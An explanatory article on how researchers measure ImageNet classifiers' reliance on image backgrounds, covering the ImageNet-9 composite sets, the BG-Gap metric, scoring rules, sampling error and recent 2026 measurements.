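# Testing how much ImageNet classifiers rely on image backgrounds

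## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on the background?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class from the colour values of the pixels and output the class with the highest score. Engineers train the network, rather than writing its rules by hand, by running it on a large number of labelled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time until the right class usually gets the highest score.

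Each label applies to the whole photograph, and ordinary training doesn't indicate which pixels belong to the *foreground* (the object that the label names) and which to the *background* (everything else). Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that a model can improve its accuracy by using any correlation between images and labels that carries over to new images. To identify a fish, it could use the water as well as the fins.

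The photographs come from ImageNet, the collection used in a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They chose 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, and searched for each class name in several languages on image search engines. Paid online workers then checked that each picture contained the object. Since 2012 the set has held 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test photographs, with one label each.

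Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. Random guessing would give 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They say top-1 accuracy on these photographs remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. The best model they tested, EVA-02, matches the original label on 91.3% of the photographs that contain an ImageNet object.

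While relabelling, they also found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the photographs show objects from more than one class. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, all of which are ImageNet classes. The keyboard is background under the definition above, even though it is a very good clue to the mouse.

### Why backgrounds predict labels

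Backgrounds carry information about labels because people choose what to photograph, and where. A well-known example is the tench, a freshwater fish. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) describes networks that score small patches of an image separately and add up the results, which lets researchers see exactly which patches produced an answer. For the tench, the patches with the most evidence often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to pose holding their catch, so fingers had become a strong predictor of the fish. However, the same networks largely ignored the forest behind a deer, so networks do not always use an informative background.

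ImageNet images also contain a lot of background for a classifier to use. Russakovsky and colleagues report that a single object fills 35.8% of the picture in the average class.

Ordinary accuracy cannot show whether a classifier relies on the background, because the validation photographs come from the same kind of web search as the training photographs and contain the same kinds of background. In 2011 the ImageNet contest organisers added a task in which a program had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance rather than its surroundings. Researchers later used those boxes to remove the object from the picture.

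### Three things "reliance" can mean

If a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a fish in water, one possible claim is that the water alone is enough for it to do so. An experimenter can test this by blacking out the fish, or covering it with more water, and running the classifier again. A model's background-only accuracy is the share of these altered pictures that it still labels correctly. High background-only accuracy is not a defect in itself, because the water is the only evidence left once the fish is gone, and "fish" is a sensible answer.

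A different claim is that the classifier needs the water to answer correctly. To test this, the experimenter keeps the fish, replaces its surroundings with black or an unrelated scene, and counts the photographs on which a right answer turns wrong. A background can be sufficient without being needed, if the fish alone would also have produced the right answer. The classifier gets some other photographs right only when it is given both the object and the background, so in those cases the background is needed but not sufficient.

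Finally, the background may *override* an object in plain view. The test image is a composite of an object from one photograph and the background of another. If the fish now sits among leaves and branches and the classifier outputs "bird", the background has overridden the fish. The wrong answer must be one associated with the background, as "bird" is with branches, because an unrelated answer such as "instrument" might result from a badly cut outline.

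Experiments do not always separate these claims. Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9, a set of edited ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, and reported that a standard network needed the background on about 35% of the test images. To represent the foreground alone, they used composites that placed it on a background from a randomly chosen class. The network may misclassify a fish in such a composite because the water is missing, because the new background points to another class, or because the pasting damaged the image. The 35% probably includes failures of all three kinds.

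### Early experiments

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, used AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They blacked out every pixel inside the object boxes and trained a new AlexNet on what remained. They dropped training pictures in which the object took up more than half the area, which left 289,031, and tested on all 50,000 validation pictures. They also trained copies on whole photographs and on crops of the objects, then tested each network on each kind of picture.

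| AlexNet trained on | Whole photographs | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects only | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

*Top-1 accuracy on each kind of test picture, from Zhu and colleagues.*

The best-known result is 14.41%, more than a hundred times the chance rate. It shows that ImageNet backgrounds contain usable information about the label, but because this network was trained without objects, it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses that information. An ordinary AlexNet scored 3.83%, which is still far above chance but hard to interpret. It had not been trained on images with large black rectangles, which may have lowered its score, but the size of the rectangle carries information about the object, which may have raised it. Xiao and colleagues later criticised the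 design because of the rectangles.

The row for whole photographs also bears on need. Without its surroundings, the ordinary network lost about 7 points, from 58.19% to 50.73%.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their networks with people. They merged the 1,000 classes into 127 so that volunteers could keep them in mind, and gave the volunteers 256 pictures at about two minutes each. On backgrounds alone, people named the right class 18.36% of the time and the network 41.65%. On objects alone, people were right 81.25% of the time and the network 75.32%. Part of the gap on backgrounds may be due to practice, because the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out pictures and the volunteers had no comparable training. The results therefore don't by themselves show that networks attend to context and people to objects.

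Current models also get a good deal of information from the background alone. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), six representative models averaged 13.3% top-1 accuracy on pictures without the object, and the best of a larger group of 35 reached roughly 40% top-5. Removing the natural context around the object lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. The background-only scores are only loosely comparable with AlexNet's 3.83%, since such scores depend heavily on how the experimenter removes the object. Still, nothing here suggests that newer models have stopped relying on the background.

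The other early experiment used unedited pictures and varied where they were taken. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals set off. No photographer picks the scene, and the background at each site hardly changes. The dataset had 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures from ten of the sites. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten sites on other days, and on pictures from nine sites that were not used in training.

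The network misclassified 19.06% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41.04% of those from new sites. Each site has its own mix of species, so a particular slope or streambed can be a clue to the animal, but that clue doesn't help at a new site. In a version of the test with cropped animals, training on all the pictures from the familiar sites instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

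Beery and colleagues also trained and tested on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background. Errors fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 points to 11, but in relative terms it grew. A new site also brings different lighting and sometimes a different type of camera, and the box still includes some of the ground around the animal. The experiment therefore shows that recognition is less accurate at new sites, and the background is one likely cause among several. Researchers still use the pictures to test how well recognition works in new places. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti to test wildlife models across regions.

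The same paper contains a now-famous example, based on only three photographs. A commercial tagging service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture. For cows by the sea, its top five tags included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Those tags were accurate but incomplete, so the example suggests more that the service needed the pasture to recognize a cow than that the background overrode the cow.

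### Is using context a fault?

People also use context, and for good reason. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba, 2003) modelled how simple statistics of a whole scene predict which objects it contains and their locations and sizes. *The role of context in object recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) reviews the evidence from psychology. In one experiment, people who had just seen a kitchen counter were better at recognising a loaf of bread and worse at recognising an object that did not belong there. Context matters most when the object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged. In a blurry street scene from the review, viewers report a car and a pedestrian, although the "pedestrian" is the same blob as the car, rotated by 90 degrees.

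Most psychologists accept that context changes what people perceive. Oliva and Torralba report that Hollingworth and Henderson disagreed, suggesting that a familiar scene only biases people's responses and doesn't affect how they perceive the object. Even on the majority view, the object matters more than its surroundings. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) found that a heavily blurred context still helped people recognize objects, but that blurring the object hurt recognition more than blurring the context did, even though it changed far fewer pixels.

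Engineers make a practical version of the same argument. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) object to the common practice of suppressing backgrounds, and show a photograph in which the owners make the dog identifiable. When Volkov and colleagues gave EVA-02 only a tight crop of the largest object in each picture, its accuracy dropped from 91.4% to 80.6%. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar framing, since such models train on full images.

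Relying on the background can cause errors when the usual association between object and background breaks. Janouskova and colleagues give the example of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow suggests a snow leopard. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) notes that suppressing the background lowers accuracy on familiar kinds of pictures, while relying on it too much lowers accuracy when conditions change. Backgrounds can also make learning harder even when they aren't misleading. In *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues trained networks to tell dog breeds apart, a task in which the background should give no clue, and found that the networks needed fewer examples when the background was removed.

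How serious the fault is depends on which of the three claims is true. If a classifier has to output some label, it is no fault to output "fish" for empty water. A classifier that needs the water to recognise a fish works as long as fish appear in water, but fails when one is lying on grass. It is much harder to defend calling a clearly visible fish a bird because of the branches behind it. That people also use context is not much of a defence, because they rely on it mainly when the object is hard to make out, and Xiao and colleagues observe that most ImageNet photographs contain an object that a person can recognise.

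## How is ImageNet-9 built, and what does each image set measure?

Telling these claims apart requires test images in which the object and the background vary separately. Xiao and colleagues made such images from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, contains 4,050 test photographs in nine broad classes, plus seven edited versions of the set. They released the test images with a public benchmark, the Backgrounds Challenge, and later papers often use that name for the images.

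### Construction

The nine classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each one groups ImageNet classes that share an ancestor in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Dog is the largest, with 116 ImageNet classes, and fish the smallest, with 16. Together they cover 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. WordNet counts dogs as carnivores, so the carnivore class holds the other carnivores, such as cats and bears. Seven of the nine are animals, and none covers furniture, food or buildings, so results on ImageNet-9 may not apply to household objects.

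The researchers used broad classes because they located each object by its bounding box, a rectangle an annotator had drawn around it, and too few ImageNet photographs have boxes to fill 370 separate classes. They kept only photographs with exactly one box. They also dropped photographs that would lose half or more of the box when cropped, because classifiers usually crop a photograph before processing it.

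ImageNet's bounding boxes include some background, and the dataset has no hand-drawn outlines. To find each object's shape, Xiao and colleagues ran a standard algorithm called GrabCut. It treats everything outside the box as background, models the colours of the object and the background, and repeatedly redraws the outline to separate those colours and follow visible edges. It works well for a red beetle on a green leaf, but less well for a green beetle, whose colour is closer to the leaf's. The researchers discarded images on which GrabCut failed completely.

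For some versions, Xiao and colleagues also had to fill the hole that the object left. They took the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the photograph that lay wholly outside the box around the object, repeated it until it covered the whole picture, and copied the part inside the box into the hole. The result often looks crude. Neural networks can fill holes much more convincingly, a technique called inpainting, but they draw on what they learned from other photographs. In Xiao and colleagues' example, a network filling a hole in a picture of a flower might paint in an insect because it has learned that one usually goes there. If the removed object was an insect, the "background-only" picture would then contain one again, and background-only accuracy would be too high. They add that inpainting can be slow and inaccurate when the hole is large, as it is in many ImageNet photographs.

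For the versions without the object, the researchers dropped pictures in which the box filled more than 90% of the area. They then went through the test pictures by hand and deleted any in which the cut-out included much of the background, the cut-out missed the object, or another object of the same class remained (the box may surround only one of two dogs). They did not check the training pictures this way, and those contain more bad cuts. Finally, they deleted pictures at random until every class and every version had the same number, which left 5,045 training and 450 test pictures per class.

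This selection favours photographs of a single object with a clean outline. If classifiers, like people, rely on context mostly when the object is hard to make out, ImageNet-9 understates how much they rely on context across the full ImageNet.

Xiao and colleagues also assembled a larger training set, IN-9L, from all the ImageNet photographs in the 370 classes, whether or not they have bounding boxes. It is about four times the size of the ImageNet-9 training set and contains no edited pictures.

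### One insect in eight versions

The paper illustrates the image sets with a photograph of an insect. The table shows what becomes of it.

| Image set | In place of the insect | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The insect | Its own background |
| Only-BG-B | A black rectangle | Its own background |
| Only-BG-T | A rectangle filled with repeated background | Its own background |
| No-FG | A black silhouette of the insect | Its own background |
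| Only-FG | The insect | Black |
| Mixed-Same | The insect | The background of another insect photograph |
| Mixed-Rand | The insect | A background from a randomly drawn class |
| Mixed-Next | The insect | A background from the next class, instrument |

*The image sets of ImageNet-9, after Xiao and colleagues.*

The new backgrounds in the three Mixed sets come from Only-BG-T pictures, so they contain filled-in areas where the original objects were cut out. Mixed-Next uses the class order given above, and fish, the last class, gets dog backgrounds.

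The researchers ran ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on every version of this photograph. It output "insect" for the original, for the background alone, and for the insect on the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand backgrounds. It misclassified the Mixed-Next version and the Only-FG version, which shows the insect on black. The background alone was therefore enough for the network to classify this photograph correctly. The error on Only-FG doesn't prove that the network needed the background, because ordinary photographs rarely have a pure black surround and the blackness itself may have caused the error.

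The three sets without the object reveal different amounts of information about it. The black rectangle in Only-BG-B indicates the object's size and proportions. No-FG also shows its outline, so a correct answer on that set is poor evidence that the background alone was enough to classify the image. A network trained on IN-9L scored 55.8% on No-FG and 34.0% on Only-BG-B. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to shape, but No-FG also keeps the real background around the object that the rectangle in Only-BG-B covers, which may contribute.

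They estimated the leak by testing networks trained on images without useful backgrounds. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on the background-only sets, where guessing gives 11.1%, presumably because the size of the hole helped it predict the label. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, in which backgrounds carry no information about the label, scored about 15%. A background-only accuracy a few points above 11.1% is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises backgrounds. Only-BG-T hides the hole best and is the usual choice for this measurement. As with Zhu and colleagues' AlexNets, the score describes an ordinary classifier only if the network was trained on whole photographs.

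### Comparing the sets

An obvious way to measure the effect of a wrong background would be to subtract accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Original. However, a Mixed-Rand picture differs from the photograph in more than its background. It has rough edges, and traces of the old background may cling to the object. Mixed-Same pictures have the same defects, so Xiao and colleagues use them as the baseline:

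BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, this difference is 82.3% − 76.3%, or 6.0 percentage points. The remaining difference, between Original and Mixed-Same, comes from compositing. It combines the damage done by editing with the effect of swapping one insect background for another, and comparing any two of the eight sets doesn't separate these effects.

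The BG-Gap slightly understates the effect of a background from the wrong class. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which uses ImageNet-9 to study how classifiers respond when a visual cue disappears, describes the Mixed-Rand backgrounds as drawn independently of the object's class. If all nine classes are equally likely, about one picture in nine gets a background from the right class by chance. A classifier should do as well on those pictures as on Mixed-Same, so the BG-Gap is eight ninths of the loss on pictures with mismatched backgrounds. For example, a gap of 6.0 points implies a loss of about 6.8 points on the mismatched pictures. Even a mismatched background may suit the object, since birds, reptiles and insects can all be found among leaves.

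A positive BG-Gap can mean that the classifier missed a helpful background or that it followed a misleading one. Telling which requires looking at its wrong answers. Mixed-Next makes this easier because all objects of a given class get backgrounds from the same other class. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) tested 72 classifiers on ImageNet-9 and counted the cases in which the background overrode the object, meaning that a model switched from the object's class to the background's class when Mixed-Next replaced Mixed-Same.

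Xiao and colleagues also compared the sets one photograph at a time. They label a photograph "BG Required" if a classifier is right on the original and on Only-BG-T but wrong on Mixed-Rand, and "BG+FG Required" if it is right only on the original. Together, these two groups make up the roughly 35% of photographs on which a network needs the background. They label a photograph "BG Fools" if the classifier is wrong on the original and on Only-BG-T but right on Mixed-Rand. All these labels depend on a single random background per object, so a different draw could move a photograph from one group to another.

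The Backgrounds Challenge also supplies backgrounds for a harsher test, in which the experimenter picks the ones most likely to mislead the classifier.

### Scoring a 1,000-class model on nine classes

A network trained on the nine broad classes outputs one of them, so it is simple to score. An ImageNet-trained model outputs one of 1,000 classes, which researchers have to convert to a broad class. The most direct method is to take the highest-scoring class and look up its broad class, so "bee" counts as correct for any insect, even a beetle. But the highest-scoring class may be one of the 630 that belong to no broad class, such as "daisy".

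Xiao and colleagues do not state how they score such an answer, but their results suggest that they count it as an error. On Only-BG-T, their ImageNet-trained models scored between 11.9% and 20.7%, while networks trained on IN-9L scored between 41.5% and 45.7%. A 1,000-class model is likely to output "daisy" for a flower bed with no insect in it, and counting that as wrong would produce low scores. Scores would also be low if ImageNet-trained models depend less on backgrounds, which is how Xiao and colleagues interpret the results. These explanations may both be partly right.

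You's study uses a different rule for its 24 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. He converts each model's 1,000 scores into probabilities, adds up the probabilities within each broad class, and takes the largest of the nine sums. Suppose a model is shown an insect and gives "daisy" a probability of 0.30, "bee" 0.25, "fly" 0.20 and "hummingbird" 0.15. Taking the highest-scoring class gives "daisy", which is an error if answers outside the 370 classes count as wrong. The sums are 0.45 for insect and 0.15 for bird, so the answer is correct under You's rule. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) compared the two approaches on other broad classes and found that summing gave higher accuracy.

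Summing is also biased toward broad classes, because small probabilities add up across their many members. A model that gave each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001 for every image would assign 0.116 to dog and 0.016 to fish, and would always predict "dog".

The choice of rule also changes the chance level. The usual figure of 11.1%, or one in nine, is correct for any method that always picks one of the nine classes. Even a model that always answers "dog" scores 11.1%, because the classes are equally large. If answers outside the 370 classes count as errors, chance is lower. A model whose answers were unrelated to the pictures would score *p*/9, where *p* is the share of pictures for which its top class is among the 370. For uniform guessing among 1,000 classes, *p* is 0.37 and chance is 4.1%.

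The lowest Only-BG-T score above, 11.9%, therefore looks like guessing when compared with the 11.1% line, but it could be nearly three times the chance rate, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing *p*.

This problem affects the BG-Gap less than background-only accuracy, because the same rule applies to both of the scores the gap compares, but it can still affect the gap. ResNet-50 had a gap of 6.0 points when trained on ImageNet and 14.3 when trained on IN-9L. Most of the difference comes from Mixed-Same, where the ImageNet-trained model scored 82.3% and the IN-9L-trained model scored 89.9%. On Mixed-Rand they scored 76.3% and 75.6%. Accepting more of the ImageNet-trained model's answers would raise its accuracy on both sets, but the published figures don't show which would rise more, so gaps computed under different rules are not strictly comparable.

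Some researchers avoid the conversion by replacing the part of the network that produces the class scores. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) keeps an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 but trains a new last layer for the nine classes, using the roughly 45,000 unedited ImageNet-9 training pictures as a baseline. The resulting model can output only the nine classes, so chance level is 11.1%. However, its score no longer measures the original classifier, because the new layer learns from photographs whose backgrounds correlate with their labels and may rely on backgrounds more or less than the old one did.

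### How precise is a BG-Gap?

A different sample of 4,050 photographs would give a somewhat different BG-Gap for the same model. The size of this sampling error depends on how many objects change from right to wrong, or back, when the background changes. Let *b* be the share of objects that a model gets right in Mixed-Same and wrong in Mixed-Rand, and *c* the share with the opposite result. Objects that it gets right in both sets, or wrong in both, cancel out, so the BG-Gap is *b* − *c*. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the gap on an unlimited supply of similar pictures, is

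√[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / 4,050]

Papers rarely report *b* and *c*, but the two accuracies limit their possible values. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a gap of 6.0 points. If the random background never turned a wrong answer into a right one, *b* would be 6%, *c* would be zero and the standard error would be 0.4 points. If success on one set were independent of success on the other, the standard error would be 0.9 points, but this is unrealistic because both sets contain the same objects. In a plausible middle case, with *b* at 9% and *c* at 3%, it is 0.5 points. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the gap is 6 points, plus or minus about one point, or 1.8 at worst.

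A comparison between two models carries the uncertainty of both. If their errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their gaps would be about 1.4 times that of a single gap, and the difference would have to exceed roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. In practice, different models tend to fail on the same pictures, which lowers this threshold, but calculating by how much requires each model's answer for every picture. A half-point difference between two models is too small to distinguish from sampling error, while the difference between 6.0 and 14.3 points is far too large to be explained by it.

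*LeVLJEPA* (2026), for example, compares a new way of training networks on captioned images with two established ones, InfoNCE and SigLIP, by training a nine-class output layer on top of each network. From Original to Mixed-Rand, accuracy falls by 17.2 points for LeVLJEPA, 18.7 for InfoNCE and 18.1 for SigLIP. The paper interprets its results as consistent with LeVLJEPA focusing more on the object. But the drops in accuracy are partly due to compositing itself. The BG-Gaps, which exclude that effect, are 11.3, 12.1 and 11.1 points. SigLIP's is the smallest, but differences of this size are within the noise on 4,050 pictures, so they aren't evidence that any of the three networks depends less on backgrounds than the others.

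Results for a single broad class are even noisier, because each class has 450 pictures, a ninth of the total. This makes the standard error about three times as large. It is 1.5 points in the middle case above and can reach almost 3 points.

The formula leaves out some sources of variation. Retraining the same network from a different random start would change its gap a little. The gap also depends on which objects happened to be paired with which backgrounds, and because Mixed-Rand is a fixed set of pictures, every model is tested on the same pairings. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) measures how much accuracy varies with the pairing, using its own composites made from photographs in another collection, COCO. It compares one deliberately difficult pairing with 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds.

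## How much do classifiers use backgrounds on average?

Xiao and colleagues made the first ImageNet-9 measurements, on networks from 2020 and earlier. Their results clearly show that the background alone can be enough for a classifier to answer correctly, and that swapping the background causes errors. It is much harder to tell from these results how often a classifier needs the background.

### Backgrounds alone

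To measure how much information the backgrounds contain, they trained a ResNet-50 on each of the three sets without objects. They tested each network on new pictures of the kind it was trained on and on the unedited photographs.

| Trained on | Same kind of picture | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-T (object covered with background) | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Only-BG-B (black rectangle) | 54.3% | 42.1% |
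| No-FG (black silhouette) | 70.9% | 48.9% |

*Accuracy of networks trained without objects, from Xiao and colleagues. Guessing gives 11.1%.*

Xiao and colleagues summarise these results as around 40 to 50%. The 70.9% is well above that range, probably because the silhouettes show the object's outline. The 49.1% in the top row is the best single measure of the information in backgrounds. That network was trained on pictures with the objects covered and tested on unedited photographs, which have no hole whose size could help identify the object.

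An ordinary network also learns to use this information, although its training doesn't force it to. A ResNet-50 trained on whole photographs scored 40.5% on Only-BG-T, compared with 50.3% for the network trained on the same number of Only-BG-T pictures, so its margin over guessing was about three quarters as large. On the pictures with black rectangles, it scored 32.9% against 54.3%, presumably because its training photographs had no such rectangles. The evidence is less clear for ImageNet-trained models. They scored only 12 to 21% on Only-BG-T, but the conversion from 1,000 classes to nine may explain part of that.

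### Objects on the wrong background

Xiao and colleagues measured the BG-Gap for five models trained on ImageNet and five trained on IN-9L, the larger set of unedited photographs in the nine classes. The gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for the ImageNet models and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for the IN-9L models.

| Model | Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
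| MobileNet-v3s | ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ShuffleNet | IN-9L | 95.7% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

*Accuracy and BG-Gap (in percentage points) for five of the ten models, from Xiao and colleagues.*

All of these models still classify most objects correctly on a random background, so the object usually matters more than its surroundings. But the gaps are large compared with the models' error rates on ordinary photographs. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L misclassifies 3.7% of the original images, and changing the class of the background lowers its accuracy by almost four times that many percentage points.

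In a further experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each kind of composite and tested it on the others. The results largely rule out the possibility that Mixed-Rand pictures are harder to classify regardless of what a network has learned about backgrounds.

| Trained on | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
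| Mixed-Same | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 75.0% |
| Mixed-Rand | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Mixed-Next | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 52.3% |

*Accuracy of four networks trained on equally many pictures, from Xiao and colleagues.*

The network trained on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the label, had practically no gap. The one trained on Mixed-Next learned to associate each object with a background from the next class in the list, and it did 30 points worse when the object had a background from its own class. On backgrounds alone it scored 8.2%, which is below chance. Since the composites in all three test sets have the same kinds of rough edges, the differences must come mainly from the associations each network learned in training.

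The table also shows that the network trained on Mixed-Rand to ignore backgrounds scored 12.7 points lower on the original photographs than the ordinary network. Most of that loss seems to come from training on composites of any kind, because the network trained on Mixed-Same scored only 1.8 points higher than the one trained on Mixed-Rand.

It is still unclear why ImageNet-trained models have smaller gaps. Xiao and colleagues first suspected that learning to tell 1,000 classes apart makes a network rely more on the object. They chose 16 ImageNet classes from each broad class, 144 in total, and trained networks on the same photographs with either 144 labels or nine. With 144 labels the gap was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than with nine. Using sixteen times as many training photographs hardly changed the gap either. Two explanations remain plausible. ImageNet training includes photographs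 from 630 other classes, which may teach a network to separate objects from scenes. The scoring may also matter, because an ImageNet-trained model can give an answer outside the nine broad classes, whereas each of the 144 labels belongs to one of them.

Xiao and colleagues conclude from these gaps that backgrounds often mislead classifiers, but some of the errors may come from losing a helpful background instead. The gaps are also averages over random pairings, and a background chosen to cause errors lowers accuracy far more.

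### How many photographs need their background?

Xiao and colleagues estimated this with their photograph-by-photograph comparison, using Mixed-Rand as a proxy for the foreground alone and Only-BG-T as a proxy for the background alone. A classifier is counted as needing a photograph's background if it is right on Original and wrong on Mixed-Rand.

By this method, the network trained on Original needed the background on about 35% of the photographs. On about 3%, the background caused an error, meaning the network gave the same wrong answer for the whole photograph and for the background alone, but the right answer when the object had a random background.

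The 35% figure has become one of the paper's headline results, but it comes from a fairly weak network. This ResNet-50, trained on about 45,000 photographs, scored 86.0% on Original, while the version trained on IN-9L scored 96.3%. The stronger version's accuracy fell by 20.7 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, compared with 32.4 points for the weaker one. The stronger version therefore "needs" the background for at least 20.7% of photographs, but probably for well below 35%.

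A more serious problem, raised earlier, is that a classifier may also fail on Mixed-Rand because of the pasting or because the new background is misleading. The other test sets give a rough idea of how much each matters.

The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on Original to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, which is more than a third of the total fall to 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. Backgrounds from the wrong class can't explain those 12 points, because Mixed-Same uses backgrounds from the right class. The drop could come from cutting and pasting, but some of it may reflect a real loss of information, because one insect's background can be more helpful than another's. Accuracy fell another 20.2 points from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. If wrong answers turn into right ones about as rarely as they do between Original and Mixed-Rand, roughly 23% of the objects depend on having a background of the right class.

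This distinction matters even more for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell by 19.9 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, so the method would imply that it needs the background on at least about a fifth of the photographs. But 13.9 of those points were lost between Original and Mixed-Same, and only 6.0 came from changing the background's class.

The new background can also cause errors. The network trained on Original scored 63.2% on Only-FG, where the object is surrounded by black, which is 9.6 points higher than on Mixed-Rand. Both datasets remove the old background, so some of the errors on Mixed-Rand probably came from the new background rather than the loss of the old one. The 9.6-point gap is only a rough measure of this effect, because black is also unfamiliar to the network but makes the object's outline easier to find.

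*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* makes a similar comparison, using plain grey instead of black. It tested how well twenty ImageNet classifiers identified animals and vehicles on grey and on eight kinds of real background. Compared with grey, 58 of the 64 combinations of object and background lowered accuracy, and the average change over all 64 was a loss of about 11 points. Accuracy fell even on some backgrounds where the objects are commonly found, by 9 points for horses on grass and 5.5 points for aeroplanes against the sky. A background can therefore make an object harder to recognise without suggesting a wrong class, perhaps because it hides the outline or adds distracting detail.

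Together these comparisons suggest that 35% is too high, even for the network it describes. But it isn't a strict upper limit, because the method could miss photographs on which the network needs a suitable background. About one in nine Mixed-Rand backgrounds happens to come from the right class, and such a background may help the network as much as the original did.

The 3% amounts to about 120 photographs. Since the network misclassified only 14% of the originals, misleading backgrounds may be involved in about a fifth of its errors. Chance can distort this result too, because a random background from the right class could have produced the right answer by itself. The figure is low partly because most objects in ImageNet appear where one would expect them, so few backgrounds are likely to mislead the network.

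### Measurements from 2026

In his audit of 72 classifiers, You avoids part of this problem by using Mixed-Same as the baseline. He counts a model as relying on a picture's background if it classifies the Mixed-Same version correctly but, on the Mixed-Rand version, either changes its answer or gives the true class a probability at least 0.20 lower. Both versions contain a pasted object, so damage from cutting it out is much less likely to be mistaken for reliance on the background. The test still can't separate the effect of losing a helpful background from the effect of adding a misleading one. It also counts some pictures that the model still classifies correctly, so its results would not be directly comparable with the 35%.

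You also examined pairs of pictures on which swapping the background changed the model's score by less than 0.02. He then altered the backgrounds in other ways and checked whether the model changed its answer or its probability for the true class shifted by at least 0.20. Ranking the pictures by the size of the first effect didn't help find the sensitive ones. It scored 0.316, where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model can therefore barely respond to one background swap but respond strongly to another change. Some of the strong responses may be due to the strangeness of the altered picture, but they are still a reason not to treat one swap with little effect as proof that the background doesn't matter.

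Newer models do not have obviously smaller BG-Gaps than models from 2020. The three networks in *LeVLJEPA* had gaps of about 11 to 12 points, although the nine-class output layers added for the test may explain part of this. Their accuracy also fell by 6 to 7 points from Original to Mixed-Same, so changing the background's class accounted for nearly two thirds of the total loss.

*Inference Dynamics* (November 2026) reports gaps of 14.1 points for a ResNet-50 and 13.1 for ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the picture into square patches. The paper mainly studies what happens to the background's influence inside the network. A network processes a picture in a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. At most layers, these numbers still correspond to positions in the picture.

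The researchers run a classifier on the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of the same object and save the activations from both runs. They then repeat the Mixed-Same run up to a chosen layer, replace the activations at the background's positions with those from the Mixed-Rand run, and let the network finish. Suppose the score for "insect" is 8 on Mixed-Same and 5 on Mixed-Rand. If replacing the activations at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.3, it reproduces 90% of the effect of changing the background. If doing so at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, it reproduces 10%, because most of the background's influence has already moved elsewhere in the network, for example to the object's positions.

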